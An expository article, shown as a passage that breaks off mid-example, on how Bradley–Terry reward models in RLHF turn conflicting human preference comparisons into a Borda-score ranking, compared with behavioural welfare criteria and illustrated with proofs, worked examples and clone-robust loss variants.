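# Borda aggregation in reward models, compared with welfare criteria for inconsistent choice

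## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and inconsistent choice

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people would find the answer. AI developers train reward models on human judgments, mostly comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants.

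But people's judgments conflict. Two people can choose differently between the same answers, or one person can choose differently on different days, yet a reward model gives each answer a single score and so a single place in a ranking. Since the 2000s, behavioural welfare economists have studied how to rank options for someone whose choices contradict each other, and they have proposed several rival rules. A fitted reward model contains such a ranking, whether or not anyone meant it as a statement about welfare. So one can ask which of the economists' rules it matches, and what a developer would get by using a different one.

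### How judgments become a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to favour answers that score well.

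RLHF is now only one part of this later training. For maths and code, developers can reward a model for a correct answer or a passing test. They use preferences where no such check exists, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a recent eight-stage training recipe from Amazon. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is especially easy for the language model to game. The team gathered no new human judgments and instead used an openly available reward model to score answers to about 76,000 prompts from a public dataset. In this way, judgments collected by one group can steer models trained by others. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, with another language model as judge.

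Collecting comparisons involves several design choices. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, describes the common interfaces. Some offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale for its early Claude models, which has no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. Annotators usually also receive detailed written instructions. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Before fitting the reward model, almost everyone reduces each judgment to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, which discards how strongly the person felt.

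This leaves a list of comparisons, each recording that one of two options is better. When the options are possible answers to a single question, the *win rate* $P(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in which people preferred $a$. If a tie counts as half a win for each option, $P(a,b)$ and $P(b,a)$ add up to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links win rates to scores. It gives each option a score $r$ and makes the chance that $a$ beats $b$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

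$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

According to Lambert, most preference tuning uses this model. The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. For each comparison, the fitting procedure charges a penalty of

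$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points the penalty is about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the penalty is about 2.13.

Suppose people compare a single pair 100 times and pick $a$ in 70 cases. No scores can fit both those 70 choices and the other 30. The penalty is smallest when $a$ leads $b$ by $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85, which is the lead at which Bradley–Terry gives $a$ a 70% chance. With one pair, the fit therefore reproduces the win rate. With three or more options, it may not reproduce every win rate, because each option has the same score in all its comparisons.

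To describe the compromise one needs a further quantity. Call the distribution from which developers draw the options they show to annotators (the people who give the judgments) the *comparison pool*, and write it $D$. The *Borda score* of an option is its average win rate against options drawn from that pool:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\,[P(a,b)]$$

An option that wins 80% of the time against half the pool and 40% of the time against the other half has a Borda score of 0.6. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this form in the eighteenth century. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by this score.

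In the last step, developers use the scores to train the language model. The standard objective is a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, the new model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta = 4$, a score gap of 0.5 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^2$, about 7.4. A slight majority among annotators can therefore give the trained model a strong tendency to write the answer they prefer.

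### Why comparisons conflict

The most obvious source of conflict is that people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Developers often see such labels only in merged form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They split over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, the figure was 24%. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and people could reasonably prefer either.

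Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause and found that more than three quarters involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The researchers did the sorting themselves and agreed with one another only moderately well, so these shares are rough. Still, the disagreements don't look like the result of careless clicking. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgments per pair on requests with no single right answer, and their annotators were often divided too.

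People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and some of the other 24 judgments may be ties rather than reversals. But if similar results hold more widely, a good part of the conflict in preference data lies within people rather than between them.

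Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give examples that use scores out of 100 rather than comparisons. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They think the first annotator probably entered a number only because the form required one, since nobody has a settled view about a greeting. They think the second may have found the reply balanced on one day and evasive on another, which are both real considerations.

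A third source is the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators told to pick the more "helpful" answer may take that to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical, so annotators who are each consistent can still contradict one another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents models from the same family as the reward model in Amazon's recipe, reports repeatedly finding pairs that even trained annotators considered ambiguous or dependent on context. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format. Writing down in advance what counted as better for each pair helped. These sources also overlap in practice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which sorts them into data, task and annotator factors, notes that ambiguous wording can lead different groups of annotators to read the same text in systematically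 different ways.

All the sources involve *hidden context*, which is anything that affected the judgment but was not given to the reward model, such as who was judging, their mood, or how they interpreted the instructions.

How much this matters depends on how one interprets the conflict. A natural interpretation of the Bradley–Terry formula is that every option has one true value, which people perceive with some random error. The conflict is then noise, and more data will average it out. If the annotators instead want different things, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the split, which still has to be resolved somehow when the model is fitted. Halpern and colleagues say that reward modelling is then no longer just statistical estimation but a form of preference aggregation. The evidence above suggests that real datasets contain plenty of both noise and real disagreement.

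### Why economists need a welfare criterion

Economists traditionally inferred welfare from choices using *revealed preference*, the assumption that someone who picks $x$ when $y$ was also available ranks $x$ above $y$. If the choices are consistent, one can derive a full ranking from them and assign each option a number, called its utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how RLHF adopted this approach with an allowance for noise, treating people as approximately maximising some reward and trying to infer that reward from their choices.

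Chambers and Hayashi (2008) use a small example in *Choice and individual welfare* to show the method's limits. You have to decide what present to give a friend, and you know that the friend picks $x$ when the options are $x$ and $y$, but picks $y$ when the options are $x$, $y$ and $z$.

One could favor $y$ because it was chosen from a larger set, or $x$ because it was chosen over $y$ when they were the only two options. Revealed preference can't decide between them, because the first choice puts $x$ above $y$, the second puts $y$ above $x$, and no ranking does both. You could discard one of the choices, but the choices themselves give no basis for deciding which. Chambers and Hayashi conclude that any ranking of the two presents involves an outside value judgment.

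An economist who only wants to describe behaviour can then decline to answer, but the person buying the present has to buy something. A developer can't decline either, because the language model will give the user some answer.

A *welfare criterion* is a rule that makes this value judgment explicit in advance. It converts choice data, consistent or not, into a ranking of what is better for the chooser. The version that Chambers and Hayashi study produces a complete ranking from how often the person picks each option from each *menu* (the set of options on offer). The input can also include framing, such as the order in which the options appeared. Chambers and Hayashi call the ranking a suitable proxy for the person's welfare rather than a true preference, since even perfectly consistent choices might not track how well someone's life goes. Their own proposal is a counting criterion. Alternatives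 include Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, Nishimura's transitive core, and Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index.

The friend's choices conflict because the menu changed. A pairwise comparison always has a menu of two, so this conflict can't appear in ordinary preference data. Conflicts there arise when the same comparison has different results on different occasions, or when majorities form a cycle, preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$.

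### Three options, one hundred judgments

The criteria can be compared on a small made-up dataset. Someone has to give a presentation tomorrow and asks an assistant for help with their nerves. Option A is a blunt reply that tells them to practise and go to bed, option B is a warm and supportive reply, and option C is B with a paragraph of padding. Each pair of options receives 100 judgments, of which 51 follow the ranking A, B, C and 49 follow the ranking B, C, A.

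| Pair | The 51 pick | The 49 pick | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | P(A,B) = 0.51 |
| A against C | A | C | P(A,C) = 0.51 |
| B against C | B | B | P(B,C) = 1 |

Random error of the Bradley–Terry kind around a single set of true values can't explain this table. If A has the same near-even win rate against B and C, then B and C must have equal scores, and B should beat C about half the time. But B always beats C, so something besides the options is affecting the judgments.

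There might be 100 people, each entirely consistent, of whom 51 want short advice, 49 want comfort, and all dislike padding. These people disagree with each other, which is the sort of problem voting theory deals with. Or there might be one person who wants brevity on 51 occasions in 100 and comfort on the other 49. That person's choices conflict, which is the case behavioural welfare economists had in mind.

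If every judgment comes from a strict ranking of the three options, the win rates in the table are enough to work out which rankings were used and how often. B always beats C, so the only possible rankings are A > B > C, B > A > C and B > C > A. A beats B only under the first, which must therefore account for 51% of the judgments. A beats C under both the first and the second, but its win rate against C is also 51%, so the second ranking is never used. The remaining 49% of judgments must follow B > C > A. The win rates don't show whether the two rankings belong to different people or to one person in two moods.

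Developers could tell the 100 consistent people from the one changeable person if they recorded who made each judgment and asked the same people again later. The consistent people would repeat their answers, and the changeable person would not. Datasets with a single comparison per annotator can't support even simpler distinctions. Halpern and colleagues note that such data look the same whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or half the population strongly prefers each. A standard reward model also has no input for the annotator's identity, and any rule that uses only the win rates must produce the same ranking of answers for the 100 people as for the one person.

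## How Bradley–Terry fitting produces a Borda ranking

In the presentation example, 51% of the judgments favour A over B and 51% favour A over C, but a reward model fitted to those judgments scores B highest. This happens because, under certain conditions, minimising the Bradley–Terry penalty ranks options by their Borda scores. The proof takes a derivative of the penalty and uses the fact that the logistic function is increasing.

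### Average wins have to match

Halpern and colleagues prove the result in a simplified setting. Take one question with a finite list of possible answers. Suppose the developer knows the exact win rate for every pair, as if from unlimited comparisons, and can give each answer any score at all. For each comparison, the developer draws two options independently from the comparison pool $D$. The average penalty, often called the population loss, is

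$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim D}\big[P(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\big]$$

Every pair can appear in either order, so this formula covers both $a$ beating $b$ and $b$ beating $a$.

Now pick one option $x$, hold all the other scores fixed, and see how the penalty changes as $r(x)$ moves. Start with a single opponent $b$, and write $s = \sigma(r(x)-r(b))$ for the predicted chance that $x$ wins. When $x$ wins, the penalty is $-\log s$, and its slope with respect to $r(x)$ is $-(1-s)$. When $x$ loses, the penalty is $-\log(1-s)$, and its slope is $s$. Since $x$ wins a share $P(x,b)$ of these comparisons, the average slope is

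$$-P(x,b)\,(1-s) + \big(1-P(x,b)\big)\,s \;=\; s - P(x,b)$$

The slope of the penalty with respect to $r(x)$ is the predicted win rate of $x$ against $b$ minus the observed one, so raising $r(x)$ reduces the penalty when the predicted rate is too low and increases it when the rate is too high.

Averaging over all opponents, and writing $D(x)$ for the chance of drawing $x$, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x)} = D(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(x)-r(b)\big) - P(x,b)\big]$$

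At the lowest point of the loss, this slope must be zero for every option. Call the scores at that point $r^*$. Since $D(x)$ is positive for any option in the pool, one can divide it out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[P(x,b)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(x)-r^*(b)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the Borda score of $x$, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for $x$. The predicted win rates for individual pairs can be wrong, but their average for each option must exactly equal that option's Borda score.

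Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, discuss the same condition for sports results, where it is known as the retrodictive criterion. They repeat an old argument for it, that results alone can hardly show that a team should have won more games than it did. But they point out that this argument overlooks the bias that a small number of games can introduce. That bias doesn't arise here because the developer knows the exact win rates, but it would with real data.

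### Why the order is the Borda order

Define a function that takes any score $t$ and returns the average win rate that the model would predict for an option with that score:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(t-r^*(b)\big)\big]$$

The balance condition then becomes $\text{Borda}(x) = f(r^*(x))$. The logistic function always rises, and an average of rising functions also rises, so $f$ is strictly increasing. For any two options $x$ and $y$ in the pool,

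$$\text{Borda}(x) > \text{Borda}(y) \iff r^*(x) > r^*(y)$$

This completes the proof. It depends on using the same $f$ for every option, which is valid because every option faces the same pool of opponents.

The theorem establishes only the order of the rewards. Reward gaps are not proportional to gaps in Borda scores, because $f$ is nonlinear. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, overstates the result when it discusses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of $r$, DPO uses a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing an answer to the old model's. The chapter derives a similar balance condition for DPO, which is reason to expect the same ranking, but then concludes that training raises the probability of answers in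 proportion to their Borda scores. The proof supports only the weaker claim, made by Halpern and colleagues, that answers with higher Borda scores get a larger relative increase in probability.

### What the proof assumes

The developer must know the win rate for every pair, but real datasets have comparisons for only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, often with one judgment each.

This result requires both options in each comparison to be drawn independently from the same pool. If an option were compared mostly with weak opponents, its average win rate would rise, but the fit would adjust its score for their weakness. No single $f$ would then map average win rates to scores.

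The Borda result assumes that each option's score can be adjusted independently. In practice, a neural network calculates every score from the same parameters, so raising one option's score can change thousands of others. The slope of the loss with respect to a single option's score then need not be zero at the best fit.

The loss must also reach its minimum at finite scores. If all 100 judgments had ranked A above B above C, moving the three scores further apart would always reduce the loss, so no finite scores would be best. Hamilton and colleagues quote a condition from Ford (1957) that rules this out. However one splits the options into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first at least once. The presentation example meets this condition even though C never beats B, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.

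Developers can also guarantee a finite minimum through regularisation, by adding a small penalty for large scores to the loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, with $\lambda > 0$, and prove that the reward order is still the Borda order when every option is equally likely to be drawn. The penalty adds a multiple of $r^*(x)$ to the predicted side of the balance condition, and that side still rises with the score. If some options are more common in the pool than others, the added term is $\lambda r^*(x)/D(x)$, which depends on how common the option is as well as on its score, so the proof no longer applies.

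Two independent draws can produce the same option twice, and the proof counts this as a tie. If every option is equally likely to be drawn, these ties pull all the Borda scores towards 0.5 without changing their order, so one can leave them out and average only over each option's rivals. Otherwise, leaving them out can change the order.

In the setting above, the fit produces a Borda ranking even if the Bradley–Terry model is false, because the proof works for any win rates. *Aggregation* is too pessimistic about this setting. It lists a correct model among the assumptions behind the link to Borda, and warns that with intransitive or context-dependent preferences the training objective no longer matches any clean voting rule. If the model is correct, meaning that some set of scores reproduces every win rate exactly, the fit finds those scores however unevenly the developer samples the pairs,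 provided that the comparisons connect all the options. If no such scores exist, the ranking depends on the sampling, as the next section explains.

### The presentation example

In the example, each option meets its two rivals equally often, so the Borda scores are simple averages:

- A: (0.51 + 0.51) / 2 = 0.51
- B: (0.49 + 1) / 2 = 0.745
- C: (0.49 + 0) / 2 = 0.245

To find the rewards, set A's score to 0, which is allowed because the scores have no natural zero. The balance conditions for A and B are then

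$$\sigma(-r_B) + \sigma(-r_C) = 1.02$$

$$\sigma(r_B) + \sigma(r_B - r_C) = 1.49$$

The solution is $r_B \approx 0.71$ and $r_C \approx -0.80$. The condition for C then holds automatically, because the win rates within each pair add up to 1.

| Result | Observed | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 51% | 33% | 18 points |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% | 18 points |
| C beats A | 49% | 31% | 18 points |

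The fitted model predicts individual pairs poorly but gets A's average right. It predicts that A beats B 33% of the time, but A actually wins slightly more than half of those comparisons. It also predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, and the two predictions average to 51%, which is A's observed average win rate.

All three differences are 18 points because the fitted model must match each option's average win rate. If it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict too many against C by the same amount, and the same holds for B and C. With three options, the errors are therefore always equal in size and form a cycle. Here, A does better than predicted against B, B against C, and C against A.

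The fit misses this cycle because of how the penalty uses the data. One can rewrite the logarithm in the penalty as

$$\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = r(a) - \log\big(e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}\big)$$

Adding this up over a dataset gives the sum of each option's reward times its number of wins, minus a term that depends on the rewards and on how often each pair met, but not on who won. When the number of meetings between each pair is fixed, the total wins (102 for A, 149 for B and 49 for C) therefore determine the fitted rewards.

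Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a method from Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 work. It reverses one judgment for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Each option loses one win and gains another, so the totals stay the same. After 49 rounds of this, A beats B in 2 of 100 judgments instead of 51, B beats C in 51 instead of 100, and A beats C in 100 instead of 51. The fitted rewards don't change, so someone who sees only the rewards can't tell whether A beats B 51 to 49 or loses 98 to 2.

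Of all the datasets with these totals, A does best against B in the original. If A won any more often against B, B would have to beat C more than 100 times out of 100 to keep its total. The fitted win rates lie somewhere in the middle of the range that the totals allow. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, among all tables of win rates with the right totals, Bradley–Terry gives the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Roughly, the fit keeps the totals and adds as little other information as possible.

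Comparing penalties also shows why B comes first. Suppose a developer matched A's results by setting A to 0.04 and both B and C to 0. These scores reproduce A's two narrow wins, but they predict an even split between B and C, when B always wins. Their average penalty is 0.693, about the same as treating every comparison as a coin toss. The actual fit reduces it to 0.575, because it does much better on B against C and only slightly worse on the comparisons involving A. The best scores that don't put B above A have an average penalty of 0.602.

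B is first in 49 judgments and second in the other 51, while A is first in 51 and last in 49. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over a narrow majority, and mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. A is the Condorcet winner here, since it beats each of the others in more than half of their comparisons, but it gets no extra Borda points for that. Without C in the pool, A would have led B by 0.04. Adding C, a padded copy of B that nobody prefers to B, gives B a lead of 0.71. With the $\beta$ of 4 used earlier, optimising the language model against these scores would multiply the odds of B over A by about 17.

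### From chess to reward models

The result is about a century old and comes from chess. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* discusses a paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, which Glickman dates to 1928 and most others to 1929. Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. He gave each player a strength $u$ and assumed that player 1 beats player 2 with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r = \log u$. He then looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable, which amounts to minimising the penalty above.

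Zermelo also proved that if everyone plays everyone else equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players by total score. Tournament organisers already ranked players this way, so his method agreed with theirs in the balanced case and extended it to unbalanced ones, which are closer to reward modelling.

According to Glickman, later researchers may not have known about Zermelo's paper. Bradley and Terry developed the same model in 1952 without citing it. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their recommendation to base comparisons on the logarithms of the strengths. A reward model now outputs these logarithms. Ford proved the ranking result again in 1957, apparently unaware of either Zermelo or Bradley and Terry.

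Bühlmann and Huber added that, among models where the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores, Bradley–Terry, which uses the logistic curve, is the only one whose fitted scores always rank players by total wins. The derivation above suggests that this is because the logistic curve gives the gap between predicted and observed wins a weight of 1 for every pair, while with another curve the weight would vary from pair to pair.

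The connection to voting came later. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) states the theorem in the form Halpern and colleagues consider closest to their own. In the standard Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Counting the presentation judgments this way gives 102 points to A, 149 to B and 49 to C. These equal the options' total wins, because an option gets one point for each rival it beats on a ballot.

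Halpern and colleagues note that earlier authors, from Zermelo onwards, assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the scores recover the true strengths, and their agreement with the Borda order is a reassuring side effect. If people disagree, there may be no true strengths to recover, and the main thing we know about what the scores mean is that they follow the Borda order.

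### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced the theorem to RLHF research. The mathematics was mostly familiar, and they cite similar results by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. Their main addition was a model of how conflicting win rates arise.

They let the utility of an option depend on two things, the option $a$ and a hidden context $z$. Each time someone makes a judgment, chance determines the context, and the person picks whichever option has the higher utility in it. If the two are equal, each wins half the time. Averaging over contexts gives the win rate:

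$$P(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

Within any single context, the judgments are perfectly consistent. Conflict only appears because the reward model sees $a$ and $b$ but not $z$.

This covers several problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Besides the annotator's identity or mood, $z$ can be the purpose of the comparison, if a developer merges data collected for different purposes. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't include which one the annotator was judging. The context can also be a fact that the annotator knows but that is missing from the model's input, such as the date. For irrational choices, $z$ can be a set of random errors, one for each option, that the person adds to the true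 values before choosing.

The theorem depends only on the win rates, so it applies equally to all of these. A careless annotator and an annotator with an unusual but serious need have the same effect on the reward order if they change the win rates by the same amount. The framework is therefore very general, but a developer can't use it to decide which contexts ought to count. Someone interested in welfare would presumably want to discount the careless clicks and keep the serious need.

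Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula that makes the Borda score easier to interpret. An option's Borda score is an average over opponents of an average over contexts, and one can take these averages in the other order. For each context, first find the share of the pool that the option beats, counting ties as half. Call this its position, $F_z(a)$. Then average over contexts:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(a)\big]$$

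If the person giving the presentation is in a mood for brevity 51% of the time, A beats both its rivals in that mood and neither in the other. Its average position, measured as the share of rivals it beats, is therefore 0.51. B beats one of its two rivals in the first mood and both in the second, so its average position is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745. Only positions matter, so B gets the same score whether it is slightly worse than A in the first mood or far worse.

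### An experiment with a hidden coin flip

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data where the two ways of averaging give very different answers. Each option is a number from 0 to 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin flip. The utility of an option below 0.8 equals its number. The utility of an option at 0.8 or above is either twice its number or zero, depending on the coin. Every option's expected utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 has the highest.

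The Borda scores follow from the formula above, if every option is equally likely to appear. When the coin lands well, the utilities are in the same order as the numbers, so option $a$ has position $a$. When it lands badly, everything from 0.8 upwards falls into a tie for last place. Those options then have position 0.1, and each option below 0.8 moves up to $a + 0.2$. Averaging the two outcomes gives

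$$\text{Borda}(a) = \begin{cases} a + 0.1 & \text{if } a < 0.8 \\ a/2 + 0.05 & \text{if } a \geq 0.8 \end{cases}$$

The Borda score rises to almost 0.9 for options just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at option 0.8, and recovers only to 0.55 at option 1. Option 1, which has the highest expected utility, therefore ties with option 0.45.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used ordinary preference learning to fit scores to comparisons of these options. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from expected utility. The experiment goes slightly beyond the theorem, which covers a finite list of options whose scores can each be set independently. Scoring these options is still much easier than scoring text, because each option is a single number and only one hidden variable matters. The option with the highest Borda score here is just below 0.8, where the coin makes no difference.

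## How sampling, labelling and model form change the ranking

Real training usually violates several of the Borda theorem's conditions. Even when the theorem holds exactly, the ranking depends on which options the developers put in the pool.

### The comparison pool

In the presentation example, each option met its two rivals equally often. Now let C make up a share $c$ of the pool, with A and B dividing the rest in any proportion. When the opponent is A or B, A scores 0.01 more than B does, counting a draw of the same option twice as a tie. When the opponent is C, A wins 51% of the time and B always wins, so A scores 0.49 less. Averaging over the pool gives

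$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.01(1-c) - 0.49c = 0.01 - 0.5c$$

A therefore outranks B only if C makes up less than 2% of the pool. People's preferences between A and B do not change at that threshold and remain split 51 to 49.

Crossing the 2% threshold takes very little data. With three options, any set of pair counts gives the same fit as independent draws from some pool, so one can convert that threshold into a number of judgments. Suppose a developer collects 100 judgments on A against B and 100 on A against C. Three judgments on B against C, all for B, are then enough to put B first.

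The threshold equals A's margin over B, here 51 − 49 = 2 percentage points. If 60% of the judgments followed the ranking A, B, C and 40% followed B, C, A, A would stay ahead until C reached 20% of the pool. The pool's composition therefore matters most when the majority is narrow, though a large enough share of padded answers can overturn even a large majority.

Padding can also help A. By the same calculation, adding a padded copy of A that everyone ranks just below A puts A in the lead whenever C's share of the pool exceeds the copy's share by less than 2 points. Someone who controls the pool could determine the winner by choosing which answer to pad.

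One argument for letting C count is that the 49 people who prefer B to A also prefer C, the warm reply with padding, to A, the blunt one. This suggests that their preference for B is more than slight, and the data contain no similar evidence about the other 51. But this evidence is equally strong whether C makes up 1% or 50% of the pool, while the Borda score gives it fifty times as much weight at 50%.

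In practice, a language model usually produces the pool. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which developers prompt their fine-tuned model for pairs of answers and show them to annotators. The pool will contain many options like C if that model tends to pad its warm replies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer can reflect sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

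### Near-duplicate answers

Voting theorists call a set of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. B and C are clones, since both rankings put C directly below B. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone to a set can't change whether the winner comes from that set. The Borda rule is not independent of clones, as the example shows.

Language models often produce clones, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) therefore defines a version of the test for reward models. When a new option is added to the data very close to an existing one, the two should get almost the same reward, and no existing reward should change much. Formally, for any tolerance $\delta$ there must be a distance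 $\varepsilon$ such that adding an option within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one keeps all these differences below $\delta$.

A counterexample proves that the standard regularised fit can fail even with a perfect copy. It has three options, X, Y and Z, and three types of annotator, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each type has its own true values and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. Their combined choices form a majority cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

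| Option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average | Average with a second Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

X has the highest average at first, but Y overtakes it when the developer copies Z, because X does badly against Z and Y does well against it. The method used above for C shows that X leads Y only while Z and its copies make up less than about 42% of the pool. Copying Z raises that share from a third to a half.

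To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues multiply the penalty for each comparison in the loss by the weights of both options. The weight $w(y)$ of an option $y$ is the share of the space of all possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other option in the data. An option in a crowded region therefore gets little weight, and a near-copy added to the data takes most of its weight from the option it resembles.

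In one example, three options lie at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth option at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new option and its neighbour at (1,1) have a combined weight of 0.42, but the new option gets 0.395 of it and the original only 0.025.

The new fit ranks options by their weighted average win rate. This is still a Borda ranking, but the pool is spread evenly over the space of answers instead of matching the developer's sample. Procaccia and colleagues also apply the weights to the regularisation term, so the penalty on large scores can no longer disturb the Borda order when some options are more common than others.

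The guarantee assumes that each annotator's values change gradually between similar answers and that annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise. Under these assumptions, two nearly identical answers split the judgments almost evenly. B and C don't fit the assumptions because B always wins. If A had half the total weight and B and C shared the rest equally, C would still have 25%, far above the 2% at which B takes the lead. The guarantee for the weighted loss covers copies that people can barely tell apart, but not padding that everyone notices and dislikes.

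The method also needs a measure of distance between answers. A common choice is to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the straight-line distance between the lists. But an embedding might place two instructions close together when they differ only by the word "not". Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but do have to specify when two answers count as close. The weighted loss depends on how well they make this judgment about meaning.

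Procaccia and colleagues tried both losses on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, answers about romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, after which answers about art overtook them. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this synthetic test to show the problem, and real answers would probably fall less neatly into categories. The test also doesn't measure how often near-copies distort real reward models.

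### Opponents of different strength

Developers may also pair options unevenly, so that some options mostly meet strong opponents and others mostly meet weak ones. Write $n(x,b)$ for the number of judgments between $x$ and $b$. The balance condition from the proof becomes

$$\sum_b n(x,b)\,P(x,b) = \sum_b n(x,b)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(b)\big)$$

The fitted model must still match each option's number of wins, but only against the opponents that option met. When every pair is compared equally often, this again gives the Borda order.

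Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the true scores are 0 for option A, 1 for option B, 3 for a strong rival and −3 for a weak rival. A is compared with the weak rival 100 times and wins 95% of the time on average. B is compared with the strong rival 100 times and wins 12% on average. A and B are compared with each other only 10 times, and A wins 27% of those on average. In total, A wins 89% of its comparisons and B wins 17%, even though B has the higher true score.

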